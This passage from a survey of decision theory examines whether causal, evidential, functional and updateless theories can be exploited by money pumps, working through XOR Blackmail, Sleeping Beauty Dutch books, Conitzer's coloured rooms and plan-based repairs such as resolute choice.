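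The main result is a proof that looking is always ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she will look, her credence in each state K is P(K | look), which is the average of the credences she might have after seeing the evidence. Whatever she sees, the act she then judges best is at least as good, by her new credences, as the act she would have chosen without looking. This also holds on average over everything she might see, so an agent who is sure that she will look has no reason to prefer not looking. The proof assumes that the evidence is free, that she will update her credences and then choose rationally, and that her final act (here, whether to bet) is not itself evidence about the states.

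A causalist who treats every ratifiable act as permissible is therefore always permitted to accept free evidence, but the proof does not show that she must. An agent who is sure she won't look has a credence of 0.1 in heads and thinks that looking would lead her into a bet worth −$0.85. So refusing to look is also ratifiable, as is paying 20 cents to avoid looking.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also gives an example in which refusing is not ratifiable, with a predictor who is right 60% of the time. In this example, looking is evidence about the coin but not looking isn't. This is inconsistent if the agent gives both acts a positive probability, because her overall credence is a weighted average of her credences conditional on each act. If she is equally likely to look and not to look, correcting the inconsistency makes refusing ratifiable here too. The proof that looking is ratifiable does not depend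 on the faulty assumption that not looking isn't evidence.

Under Schwarz's best-equilibrium rule, the agent would look in the 90% case, because an agent who expects to look also expects to gain 35 cents. But an agent who accepts any ratifiable act can still pay to remain ignorant.

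## Blackmail letters and repeated awakenings: further exploits of evidential agents

An EDT agent who pays to avoid information is protecting herself from a later choice. She will also pay when she faces no later choice, if the payment is good news about something it cannot change.

### A letter about termites

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a case of this kind involving an AI system that trades shares. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses a household version and calls it XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

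A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter asking for it. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: she has termites, or she will pay. The letter explains this rule. If his forecasts are perfect, there are four possible results:

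| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Once she has the letter, she knows that she has termites if she refuses and doesn't if she pays. If she follows EDT, she values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent with credence q in termites values refusing at −$1,000,000q and paying at $1,000 less, so she refuses.

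Paying does not change the chance of termites, because they were in the house or not before the predictor wrote. An owner's willingness to pay affects only whether she gets a letter. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 10,000 owners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Houses with termites | Letters | Paid to the predictor | Average loss per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
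| Payers | 100 | 9,900 | $9.9 million | $10,990 |
| Refusers | 100 | 100 | $0 | $10,000 |

The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, so it gives a gap of $1,000 between paying and refusing instead of $990, but refusing is better either way.

The gap is much larger with Soares and Fallenstein's amounts. Their trading system faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor demands $100 million. A system that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, while one that pays loses $100.2 million. Before any letter arrives, EDT itself recommends committing to refuse, even at a price of up to $99.6 million.

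The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If his forecasts of whether a homeowner will pay are 90% accurate, one who gets a letter has an 8.3% chance of termites if she refuses and a 0.1% chance if she pays. That difference is worth about $82,000 to an EDT agent. She would pay the $1,000 at any accuracy above about 51.3%. The trading system would pay $100 million only at an accuracy above about 99.8%.

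Before the letter comes, the homeowner faces only an expected loss, because the predictor never sends the letter to a payer who has termites. Once she receives it, paying costs her $1,000 for certain, whether or not the house has termites.

### What an evidentialist can reply

An evidentialist can point out that among owners who receive a letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Ahmed defends one-boxing by comparing people with the same information in this way. But one-boxers are also richer than two-boxers as a group, whereas payers are poorer than refusers as a group. Payers do better only among owners who get letters, because the predictor writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with damaged ones.

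Another possible reply is the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed for cases where a common cause produces both an act and a bad outcome. If the cause works through the agent's desires, and she already knows what she desires, the act gives her no further evidence about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that the defence fails for the homeowner, who pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Self-knowledge does not remove the correlation, which comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters. They add that she pays even if she knows she will, and that only a credence of zero in paying would stop her, because she could then no longer evaluate that option.

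They also say, too quickly, that ratification cannot save her. If she is sure that she will pay, she is sure that she has no termites, and by CDT's standard she would rather keep her $1,000. If she is sure that she will refuse, she expects termites, but paying would not remove them. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable option. An evidentialist who accepted only ratifiable acts would keep her money, although she would also have to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

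She could object instead that the predictor knows whether she has termites and she does not. Gustafsson's condition for a money pump rules out such an advantage, so XOR Blackmail is not strictly a money pump. This weakens the case against her, but she learns from the letter exactly how the predictor used his knowledge, and an agent who knows no more than she does can refuse and pay him nothing.

*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) suggests that if the predictor simulates the homeowner, she is unsure whether she is the real reader or the simulated one. She then reasons more as if she had not yet received a letter. Whether this stops her from paying depends on how she counts her own experiences. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter. She then reads it at least once whether or not she has termites, so she may conclude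 that reading it is no evidence about termites, keep her estimate at 1% and refuse. But if she gives twice the weight to possibilities in which she reads the letter twice, her estimate is 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $15,000 to her, so she pays.

A commenter on Treutlein's post replies that attackers can target followers of any decision theory, and that people who pay ransoms often think they did well. The first point is fair, since the box seller targets followers of CDT. The ransom comparison fits this case badly, because a ransom usually buys something. The predictor did not bring the termites and makes no threat, and Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that the case is not what people normally mean by blackmail.

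### Whether the baseball bets are a money pump

Arntzenius's baseball bets may also look like a money pump, since a predictor's announcements lead an EDT agent to back the Red Sox every time and lose money on average.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed compares her to someone deciding whether to have a medical check-up on a Monday morning. People who go are ill that week 90% of the time, and people who stay away are ill 10% of the time:

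| | Well this week | Ill this week | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No check-up | 2 | −1 | 1.7 |

People who stay away do better on average, but this is no reason for someone who has been fainting all weekend to stay away. Ahmed thinks the announcement makes the bettor's long-run averages irrelevant in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect because the fainting does not depend on whether the patient later goes to the doctor, while the announcement depends on how the bettor will bet. The predictor therefore cannot make a true announcement to every possible bettor. Suppose someone backs the Yankees if told that she will win and the Red Sox if told that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false. This supports Ahmed and Price's suspicion that the example is incoherent, but the predictor can still make a true announcement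 to an EDT agent who always backs the Red Sox.

A better reason to deny that this is a money pump is that the agent has to bet. Suppose she could decline, and the predictor announced what would happen if she bet. She would back the Red Sox after good news and decline after bad news, earning 20 cents a game on average. Her original loss is only an expected one, and it requires both a forced bet and a predictor who can foresee her choices and the results of the games.

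### Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle Adam Elga published in 2000, shows how a bookmaker can exploit an evidentialist without using a predictor.

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she does not remember Monday's awakening. She knows these rules, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say ½, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say ⅓, because only a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experiment were repeated many times.

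Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. A halfer considers every bet fair, and would be eager to accept them if the terms were slightly better. But together the bets leave her 5 poorer however the coin lands, because on heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice.

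A halfer who uses EDT avoids the Dutch book. When she wakes, she assumes that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days. Accepting is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so she refuses. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who use EDT and thirders who use CDT are safe from Dutch books in this puzzle and its variants, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still defends the halfer's answer this way, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the puzzle.

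### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops the assumption that every awakening is alike. Beauty now wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she again doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

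On Sunday, a bookmaker offers one bet that costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and returns 33 if the second coin lands "opposite". He offers nothing in a grey room.

| Net result | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | 22 | −20 |
| Bet in Monday's room | −24 | 9 |
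| Bet in Tuesday's room | None | 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = 1, so she accepts it. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. This could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so her credence in "opposite" is ⅔. The two theories then value the bet differently:

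CDT: ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2

EDT: ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

The EDT agent uses 18 instead of 9 in her calculation because accepting in the white room is evidence that she also accepts in the black one. She accepts in both rooms and loses 2 however the coins land, although she could have refused every bet. The CDT agent avoids this loss by refusing the later bets, but *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* presents bets against agents like her.

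The EDT agent loses money even if she foresees her later choices. On Sunday she can work out that she will accept the later bets and lose an average of 3 on them (½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3). Adding Sunday's bet turns this into a certain loss of 2, so she still wants it. Like the box buyer on Monday, she pays to reduce her losses from choices she expects to make later.

Conitzer traces her mistake to a biased selection of cases. Accepting in a black room loses money only when the second room is grey, and she can see from the white walls that she is not in that case. She therefore counts the possible gain from accepting in a black room but not the possible loss.

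The argument requires her choice in one situation to be evidence about her choice in a different but symmetric situation. If it were not, she would value the bet at −2, as a CDT agent does. She could escape the argument by denying this connection, but that is implausible if she knows, for example, that room colour does not affect the part of her brain that makes decisions. The connection need not be perfect. If accepting in the white room, compared with refusing, raises her probability of accepting in the black one by d, the bet is worth 6d − 2, which is positive for any d above ⅓.

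The Sleeping Beauty case is a stronger case against EDT than XOR Blackmail because nobody has to predict what Beauty will do, and the bookmaker knows nothing that she doesn't. He could sleep and wake beside her, forget what she forgets, and still know which bet to offer.

Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two psychological twins share a joint account. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black. They cannot communicate, and each treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. Together they lose 2 in every state. Conitzer is less sure that a loss shared by two people shows irrationality, but points out that the twins, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, want exactly the same thing. An evidentialist might respond by ignoring evidence about other similar choices and counting only evidence about the environment, such as a predictor's forecast,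 but it is not clear that this restricted version of EDT would be coherent.

### Paying for more bad news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but many philosophers think one-boxing is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case that they think supports the complaint better. The only predictor it needs is the agent's knowledge of his own habits.

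Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John or release him unharmed. Before he learns the result, they show him a red or green light in each of two rounds. The probability of red is 0.9 if he will be tortured and 0.1 if he will be released. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He forgets the first round before the second, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

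Paying cannot influence the coin. But it does produce more red lights, including for prisoners who will go free, as the averages for 1,000 prisoners of each kind show:

| | Tortured | Red lights seen by those tortured | Red lights seen by those released | Share of red lights that precede torture | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% | $0 |
| Pay on red | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% | $1,090 |

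When John sees red, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9 if he refuses and about 0.867 if he pays. He will pay at most $2, so under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. Once he sees red, he is certain to lose $1 or $2. Before the first light, his expected loss is $1.09, since he pays nothing if both lights are green.

John has no later choice to protect, unlike the agents who pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the argument from riches counts against EDT here, because payers have less money than those who refuse and are tortured just as often. Payers do better only when outcomes are averaged per red light, a measure that counts some prisoners twice.

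Ahmed has argued that "ostrich-like" can mean several things, and reserves the term for theories that would recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but reply that John's payment is a mistake whatever one calls it. They acknowledge that requiring acts to be ratifiable would probably change EDT's advice, but reject the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option, as it does for the box buyer.

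Another objection comes from philosophers who hold that seeing red should tell John only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he paid, so he would keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by adding another coin that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and the figures of 0.9 and 0.867 hold on all the major views.

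This repair makes the case depend on the same assumption as Conitzer's bets, that an agent's choices are evidence about each other. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If he pays now, the only light he can change is a later bright one, so this payment alone doesn't change his credence that he faces torture. Paying is good news only because it suggests that he would also pay on seeing a bright red light, and may already have done so. An evidentialist can avoid both losses by denying the assumption, but John would then have to believe that what he does under a dim light is no evidence of what he would do under a bright one.

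## Choosing whole plans, and what every theory must give up

Many of the agents in these cases pay to prevent a choice they expect to make later. One fix is to change how they make the later choice, so that they carry out the plan they would have committed to at the start. They then don't need a way to bind themselves, because their decision theory already requires them to follow the plan.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the causal version of this idea policy-CDT. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a theory of this kind for artificial agents, whose choices others may predict or simulate. In the Opt-Out case, the box buyer has four plans on Monday:

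| Plan | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Refuse, then buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Refuse, then buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying neither does 20 cents better than paying in every column, so policy-CDT never recommends paying, and the sure loss disappears.

But the buyer may still lose money. Suppose he uses CDT's formula to compare the plans on Monday, after the seller has made her forecast. At least one plan that includes a purchase then looks worth 50 cents or more, so he refuses the opt-out, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, which is more than the 20 cents the opt-out would have cost. Policy-CDT makes no difference to the single offer, where a plan is just an act.

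Something similar happens in Spencer's Two Rooms. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces CDT's trouble there to the fact that causalists value present and future acts differently. The paper suggests a version of CDT that removes this difference and so respects Spencer's Guaranteed Principle in that case. Suppose the predictor has already made his forecast, and the agent applies CDT's formula to whole plans. Taking one of the boxes in the second room then looks worth at least $50, so she passes up the $35 in the first room, as the principle requires. But she also passes up the $40 envelope, and the box she takes is probably empty, whereas an ordinary CDT agent would have left with $35.

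### When a plan begins

The buyer does better if he follows a plan made before the forecast. On Saturday, a commitment would still influence what the seller puts in the boxes. Committing to buy either box would be worth −$0.25, so he would commit to buying neither, and if he follows that plan on Tuesday, he keeps his dollar. Policy-CDT therefore needs a rule for choosing the earlier moment at which plans are evaluated.

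Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the rule that an agent should follow the plan CDT would have committed her to before her first decision in the scenario. They object that an irrelevant decision can then change the verdict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she chooses between one box and two on Saturday. A commitment made before Thursday's decision would have influenced the scan, so CDT would have committed her to one-boxing, and under the rule she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, and just before it CDT would have committed her to taking both boxes. Yet the peppermint influences neither the scan nor the boxes, and on Thursday she may not even have known that the scan and the choice of boxes would follow.

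A causalist could fix the moment permanently, perhaps at the start of adult life. The peppermint would no longer matter, but the agent's choice would depend on the date of the scan. She would take one box if the predictor scanned her a day after that moment and both boxes if he scanned her a day before.

In their second example, the buyer's wife decides whether to pay on Monday. The couple have a joint bank account, the same beliefs and the same decision theory. If they use standard CDT, she pays the 20 cents for the same reason that he would have paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how policy-CDT should apply here. If each spouse has a separate plan, the husband's covers only Tuesday's choice, so he would buy a box. His wife will therefore pay to stop him, and the couple again face a sure loss. If both choices belong to a single plan, the theory needs a rule for when different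 people's choices form one plan. Anyone who agrees with Hedden that a person's selves at two times are much like two people will find it hard to treat the couple differently from a single buyer.

An EDT couple avoid the question, because the husband would decline both boxes and his wife has no purchase to prevent.

### Resolute choice

In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a more general form of the repair, called resolute choice. A resolute agent updates her beliefs as she learns, but carries out the plan she chose in advance, even if she would now choose differently. She can use either causal or evidential decision theory to choose the plan.

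Resoluteness would save an agent money in most sequences where she pays to restrain her later self. The EDT agent in Wells's coin-and-light case would plan to look at the light and take the box without paying the $2,000 fee, gaining $1,000 on average. Conitzer's Beauty would accept Sunday's bet and refuse the later ones, gaining 1 on average instead of losing 2 for certain. In Gallow's three-box case, a CDT agent would name a box, keep it and save $60. But resoluteness doesn't help an agent who had no chance to plan. A CDT agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the forecast takes both boxes, because she has no earlier plan to follow.

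The drawback is that a resolute agent sometimes acts against her present estimate of value. When Wells's light is on, the EDT agent must take the box for free to keep to her plan, although she estimates that this is $333 worse than buying it. Similarly, the box buyer who sticks to Saturday's plan declines both boxes on Tuesday, although at least one of them looks 50 cents better to him than declining.

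Such agents violate a principle that McClennen calls separability. It implies that what an agent should do at a choice point does not depend on the choices she has already faced or could have faced instead. The peppermint case is a violation of separability, and many philosophers would count it against any theory that permits it.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay that classifies decision theories, offers a defence. When an agent plans what to do if she sees a certain thing, she is evaluating a whole gamble, including the outcomes in which she sees something else. Once she has seen it, she is evaluating only what is left of the gamble. These are different questions, so they may have different answers. Weatherson holds that the answers should agree, at least in problems with only one real choice, but he acknowledges that an agent who violates this requirement need not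 face a sure loss.

The defence makes resolute choice coherent, but offers little help to an agent wondering why she should keep to her plan now. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory tells agents to give priority to the perspective they have when they decide. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, finds a conflict in resolute choice between two jobs of a theory of rationality, assessing conduct and guiding action. On a related view from Schwarz, a later self bound to a plan would only execute it and would no longer decide anything on the basis of her own information and goals, so resoluteness would avoid bad later choices by removing the choice.

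### Functional and updateless theories

Some theories recommend following the better plan even to an agent who never made a plan. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates this with an election. A citizen deciding whether to stay home can consider what would happen if only her vote changed, or if everyone who reasons sufficiently like her stayed home too.

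Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the second calculation. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and evaluates each option by what would follow if the procedure produced it. If a predictor made his forecast by working through the same procedure, a different output would have meant a different forecast. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, the agent chooses a plan from the point of view she had before making any observations, then takes the action the plan assigns to the observations she has made.

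The two proposals overlap but differ in their foundations. One of the originators of FDT recalls in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that Dai hoped to derive the right answers from conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but to include uncertainty about logical facts. The main FDT paper instead emphasises reasoning with causal graphs.

If the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, the theories give this advice:

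| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT and updateless theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Adversarial Offer | Buy a box | Buy neither | Buy neither |
| Monday opt-out | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

The peppermint and the date of the scan make no difference to these theories, because the forecast depends on the procedure no matter when the predictor makes it.

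The last column contains no exploitation, but its theory has a drawback when both boxes are transparent. Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate and puts the million in the larger box only for people he expects to leave the $1,000 whatever they see. People who leave the $1,000 end up far richer on average than people who take it. But one in ten of those who leave it find the larger box empty. They can see the $1,000 in the other box, and their theory requires them to leave it and get nothing. An updateless agent would say that this loss is part of a profitable plan. A causalist or an evidentialist would answer that the plan can no longer profit someone who has seen the empty box.

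FDT also needs an account of what would be different if a procedure gave an output that it does not give. If the procedure is deterministic, this means reasoning about something impossible, like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. It is fairly clear what would be different when the predictor runs a copy of the agent, but less clear when he relies on a statistical pattern.

This matters in the box seller's case because she needs only 55% accuracy and could get it from customers' age or shopping habits. If the seller's forecast would have been the same whatever the buyer's decision procedure recommended, an FDT buyer treats it as fixed, as a CDT buyer does, and buys a box. An EDT buyer would still decline, because EDT requires only a correlation between the buyer's choice and the forecast.

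### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

The other repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss changes how the buyer deals with uncertainty. He may have no good reason to settle on one probability that B1 holds money, so he considers a set of probability distributions. He values each option at its lowest expected value on any distribution in the set, and chooses the option for which this worst case is best. Suppose the set contains these two distributions and everything between them:

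| | B1 full: 0.2, B2 full: 0.8 | B1 full: 0.8, B2 full: 0.2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.40 | $1.40 | −$0.40 |
| Buy B2 | $1.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

He buys neither box. He can foresee this on Monday, so he has no reason to pay for the opt-out.

He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If his probabilities for the million range from 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest expected value is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. An act that does better in every state also has a higher expected value under every probability distribution, so the rule respects causal dominance.

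The protection depends on how wide the set of beliefs is. If the buyer is sure that each box has at least a 0.4 chance of being full, the worst-case expected gain from either is 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys one. The safest set includes the beliefs he would have just after buying B1 and just after buying B2, when he would give the box he had bought a 0.25 chance of being full. The seller profits only if 0.25 times the prize is less than $1, so with this set, both boxes have a negative worst-case expected gain whenever she would profit.

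The rule also gives him a reason to toss a coin, which standard CDT never does. Suppose he is sure that at least one box is full and that the seller cannot foresee or detect the toss. Choosing by a fair coin is then worth at least $0.50 on every distribution in the set, so it is his best option and he would pay to use it.

The two boxes are roughly complementary bets, since one is full whenever the other is empty. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must always accept one of two complementary bets offered at favourable prices, as an agent who maximises expected utility on a single probability distribution does. Seamus Bradley argues that this requirement should not apply to an agent with imprecise probabilities. In the Adversarial Offer, the causalist loses money by meeting it.

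But this kind of caution leads to dynamic inconsistency even without a predictor. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) connects the inconsistency to violations of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a comparison between two options should ignore the states in which they have the same outcome.

A familiar urn example shows how this happens. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins $90 if a yellow ball is drawn. Otherwise, he learns that the ball isn't yellow, guesses red or black, and wins $90 if he is right. At the outset, the plan to guess black wins on 60 of the 90 balls, so its expected value is $60 whatever the proportions. The plan to guess red may win on as few as 30 balls, so its expected value could be as low as $30. He therefore plans to guess black. But once he learns that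 the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black may be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least ⅓, so he guesses red. If he foresees this, he will pay up to $30 at the outset to bind himself to guessing black, which he could have done later for free.

The worst-case rule also doesn't help in Gallow's case with three boxes. Once the agent has named a box, paying to switch looks $10 better whatever her credences, so its worst case is better too. The rule therefore protects causalists from the box seller but not from the assistant.

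### An inconsistency that other theories share

In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Gerard Rothfus considered Ahmed's argument that causalists are dynamically inconsistent, and used an example of Brian Skyrms's to show that evidentialists do little better. Rothfus's 2024 paper of the same title makes the same assumptions about the agent's beliefs as the charges against CDT and EDT, and shows that every decision theory satisfying a pair of attractive postulates is then dynamically inconsistent too. A critic who rejects CDT for its inconsistency therefore can't assume that some equally attractive theory is free of it.

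*Deference and Decision*, listed as forthcoming on Rothfus's page in the PhilPeople directory of philosophers, presents a related theorem about two plausible principles. The first is that an agent should never assess her options by the value of events that her evidence rules out. The second is that if she knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, she should do it now. According to the theorem, no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree.

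One can derive the conflict from Wells's coin-and-light case, assuming a perfect predictor and a theory that satisfies the first principle and follows EDT and CDT whenever the two agree.

1. Before the agent sees the light, EDT values taking the box for free at $1,000 and buying it at −$2,000. CDT also prefers taking it for free, since the $3,000 price buys no change in the contents. The theory must therefore recommend taking it for free.
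2. If the light is on, EDT values buying at $3,000 and taking the box for free at $2,667. CDT disagrees because it also counts what each act would bring if the forecast were wrong. The agent's evidence rules out a wrong forecast, so by the first principle those payoffs cannot matter. Change them so that buying is worth $3,000 and taking the box for free is worth $2,667 even then. CDT now agrees with EDT that she should buy, so the theory must recommend buying, both here and with the original payoffs.
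3. If the light is off, the same reasoning applies with −$3,667 for buying and −$4,000 for taking the box for free. The theory must again recommend buying.

The agent therefore knows, before she looks, that she would buy if she were better informed. According to the second principle, she should buy now, but by the first step she must take the box for free. Such an agent would also plan to take the box for free and then not follow the plan, which is how Wells's EDT agent ends up paying $2,000.

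The theories avoid the contradiction by violating different principles. EDT violates the second, because its followers don't defer to their better-informed selves. CDT violates the first, because it uses the payoffs of combinations that cannot occur. Followers of FDT and updateless theories don't always do what EDT and CDT both recommend. For example, they leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

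To avoid the 2024 result, one likewise has to give up one of its postulates, accept dynamic inconsistency, or deny that a rational agent can have the beliefs that lead to it. Whether EDT is dynamically inconsistent may also depend partly on how one values a plan. In a doctoral thesis, *The Logic of Planning* (2020), Rothfus represents plans as conditionals, such as "if the light is on, I take the box for free", and argues that EDT's rule leads to inconsistency on some interpretations of these conditionals but not on others.

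The thesis resolves the puzzle for causalists by restricting their beliefs. A principle called Autonomy requires a rational agent to treat her acts as evidence only about what she thinks they influence. Rothfus proves that causalists who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent, and gives a method for turning violations of it into inconsistencies. Under Autonomy, acts provide no evidence about an earlier forecast, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choices, including taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski also wanted causal and conditional expectations to agree, but proposed moving the causal ones towards the conditional ones, which leads to one-boxing.

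A box buyer who satisfies Autonomy avoids the Monday fee but can still lose money to the seller. On Monday he expects to gain at least $0.50 on Tuesday, so he doesn't pay to opt out. He then buys whichever box he thinks is more likely to be full. He gives that box at least a ½ probability of holding money, so he must think the seller had at most an even chance of predicting his choice. If she is right 75% of the time, he loses an average of $0.25 per purchase. To keep satisfying Autonomy, he must give her at most an even chance next time too, however many of his past purchases she has predicted.

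## Whether exploitability shows that a decision theory is wrong

Since Rothfus's results leave every theory with something to give up, a critic who rejects CDT or EDT for losing money has to explain why that fault is decisive. The argument needs a premise that connects being exploitable with being wrong. Critics can state it in several strengths, here for an agent who knows the rules and wants only money:

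- No sure loss: if she can keep her money by declining every offer, her theory must not lead her through choices that leave her poorer in every possible state.
- No voluntary expected loss: if she can keep her money by declining every offer, her theory must not lead her through choices that leave her poorer on average.
- No dominated sequence: her theory must not lead her through one sequence of choices if another open to her would have left her richer in every state.

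The cases break these conditions in different patterns:

| Agent and choice | Sure loss | Expected loss | Dominated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem | No | No | Yes |
| CDT agent buys a box in the Adversarial Offer | No | Disputed | No |
| CDT agent pays to opt out on Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EDT agent bets in Conitzer's coloured rooms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

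### Which conditions are neutral

The ban on dominated sequences can't settle a dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. A sequence can consist of a single choice, and in that case the ban is just causal dominance, which requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist therefore has no reason to accept the ban. A causalist can't easily use it against her either, because a CDT agent also makes a dominated pair of choices in Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance.

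Whether the box buyer breaks the ban on expected losses depends on how the expectation is calculated. If it is calculated with CDT's formula, no CDT agent could break the ban at the moment of choice, because he buys only when buying looks better than declining. If it is calculated with conditional probabilities, the buyer does break the ban, but the ban then assumes EDT.

One might avoid the formulas by counting the money that changes hands over many sales. Box buyers do worse than people who decline, even if one compares only people who face the same boxes, as Schwarz does for Newcomb's problem. Suppose CDT buyers take each box equally often, and consider only the sales in which B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. Three-quarters of these buyers take B1 and lose $1, while a quarter take B2 and gain $2, so they lose 25 cents on average. Anyone who declines the same two boxes loses nothing. The result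 is the same when B2 is the empty box. A causalist can still say that each losing buyer would have profited from the other box, but he can't dismiss the average loss as the result of comparing people who face different boxes.

A sure loss avoids the dispute about expectations, because a result that is negative in every state has a negative expectation whatever the probabilities. The two sides may still disagree about which states are possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer count the Adversarial Offer with a perfect seller as a Dutch book. But a causalist who lists the states before the buyer takes B1 includes one in which the seller forecast B2 and B1 contains money, so he can deny that the loss is sure. He can't deny that the Monday payment is a sure loss, because it costs the buyer 20 cents whatever the seller forecast.

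A more serious difficulty is that whether an agent has made a loss depends on the point from which we measure it. The agent in Spencer's Two Rooms seems no wiser than the Monday buyer, but she ends up richer than she began, so a ban on losses doesn't cover her. If we extend the ban to any result that is worse in every state than an available alternative, it becomes the ban on dominated sequences again, which rules out one-boxing.

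A narrower extension works better. It forbids an agent to end up, for certain, with less than a fixed sum she could have guaranteed herself. The Monday buyer breaks this rule by finishing with −$0.20 when he could have guaranteed $0. The agent in Two Rooms breaks it by taking $35 when she could have guaranteed $40, and Conitzer's Beauty breaks it because she could have guaranteed $0 by refusing every bet. A one-boxer doesn't break it, because taking both boxes guarantees only $1,000 and she is not certain to finish with less. The rule is close to Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, and it favours neither theory.

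### Why a voluntary loss seems worse than a missed gain

The best reason to care about losses from a money pump is that the agent could have avoided them at no cost. Unlike the million that a two-boxer misses in Newcomb's problem, these losses also give other people a motive to set up the pump.

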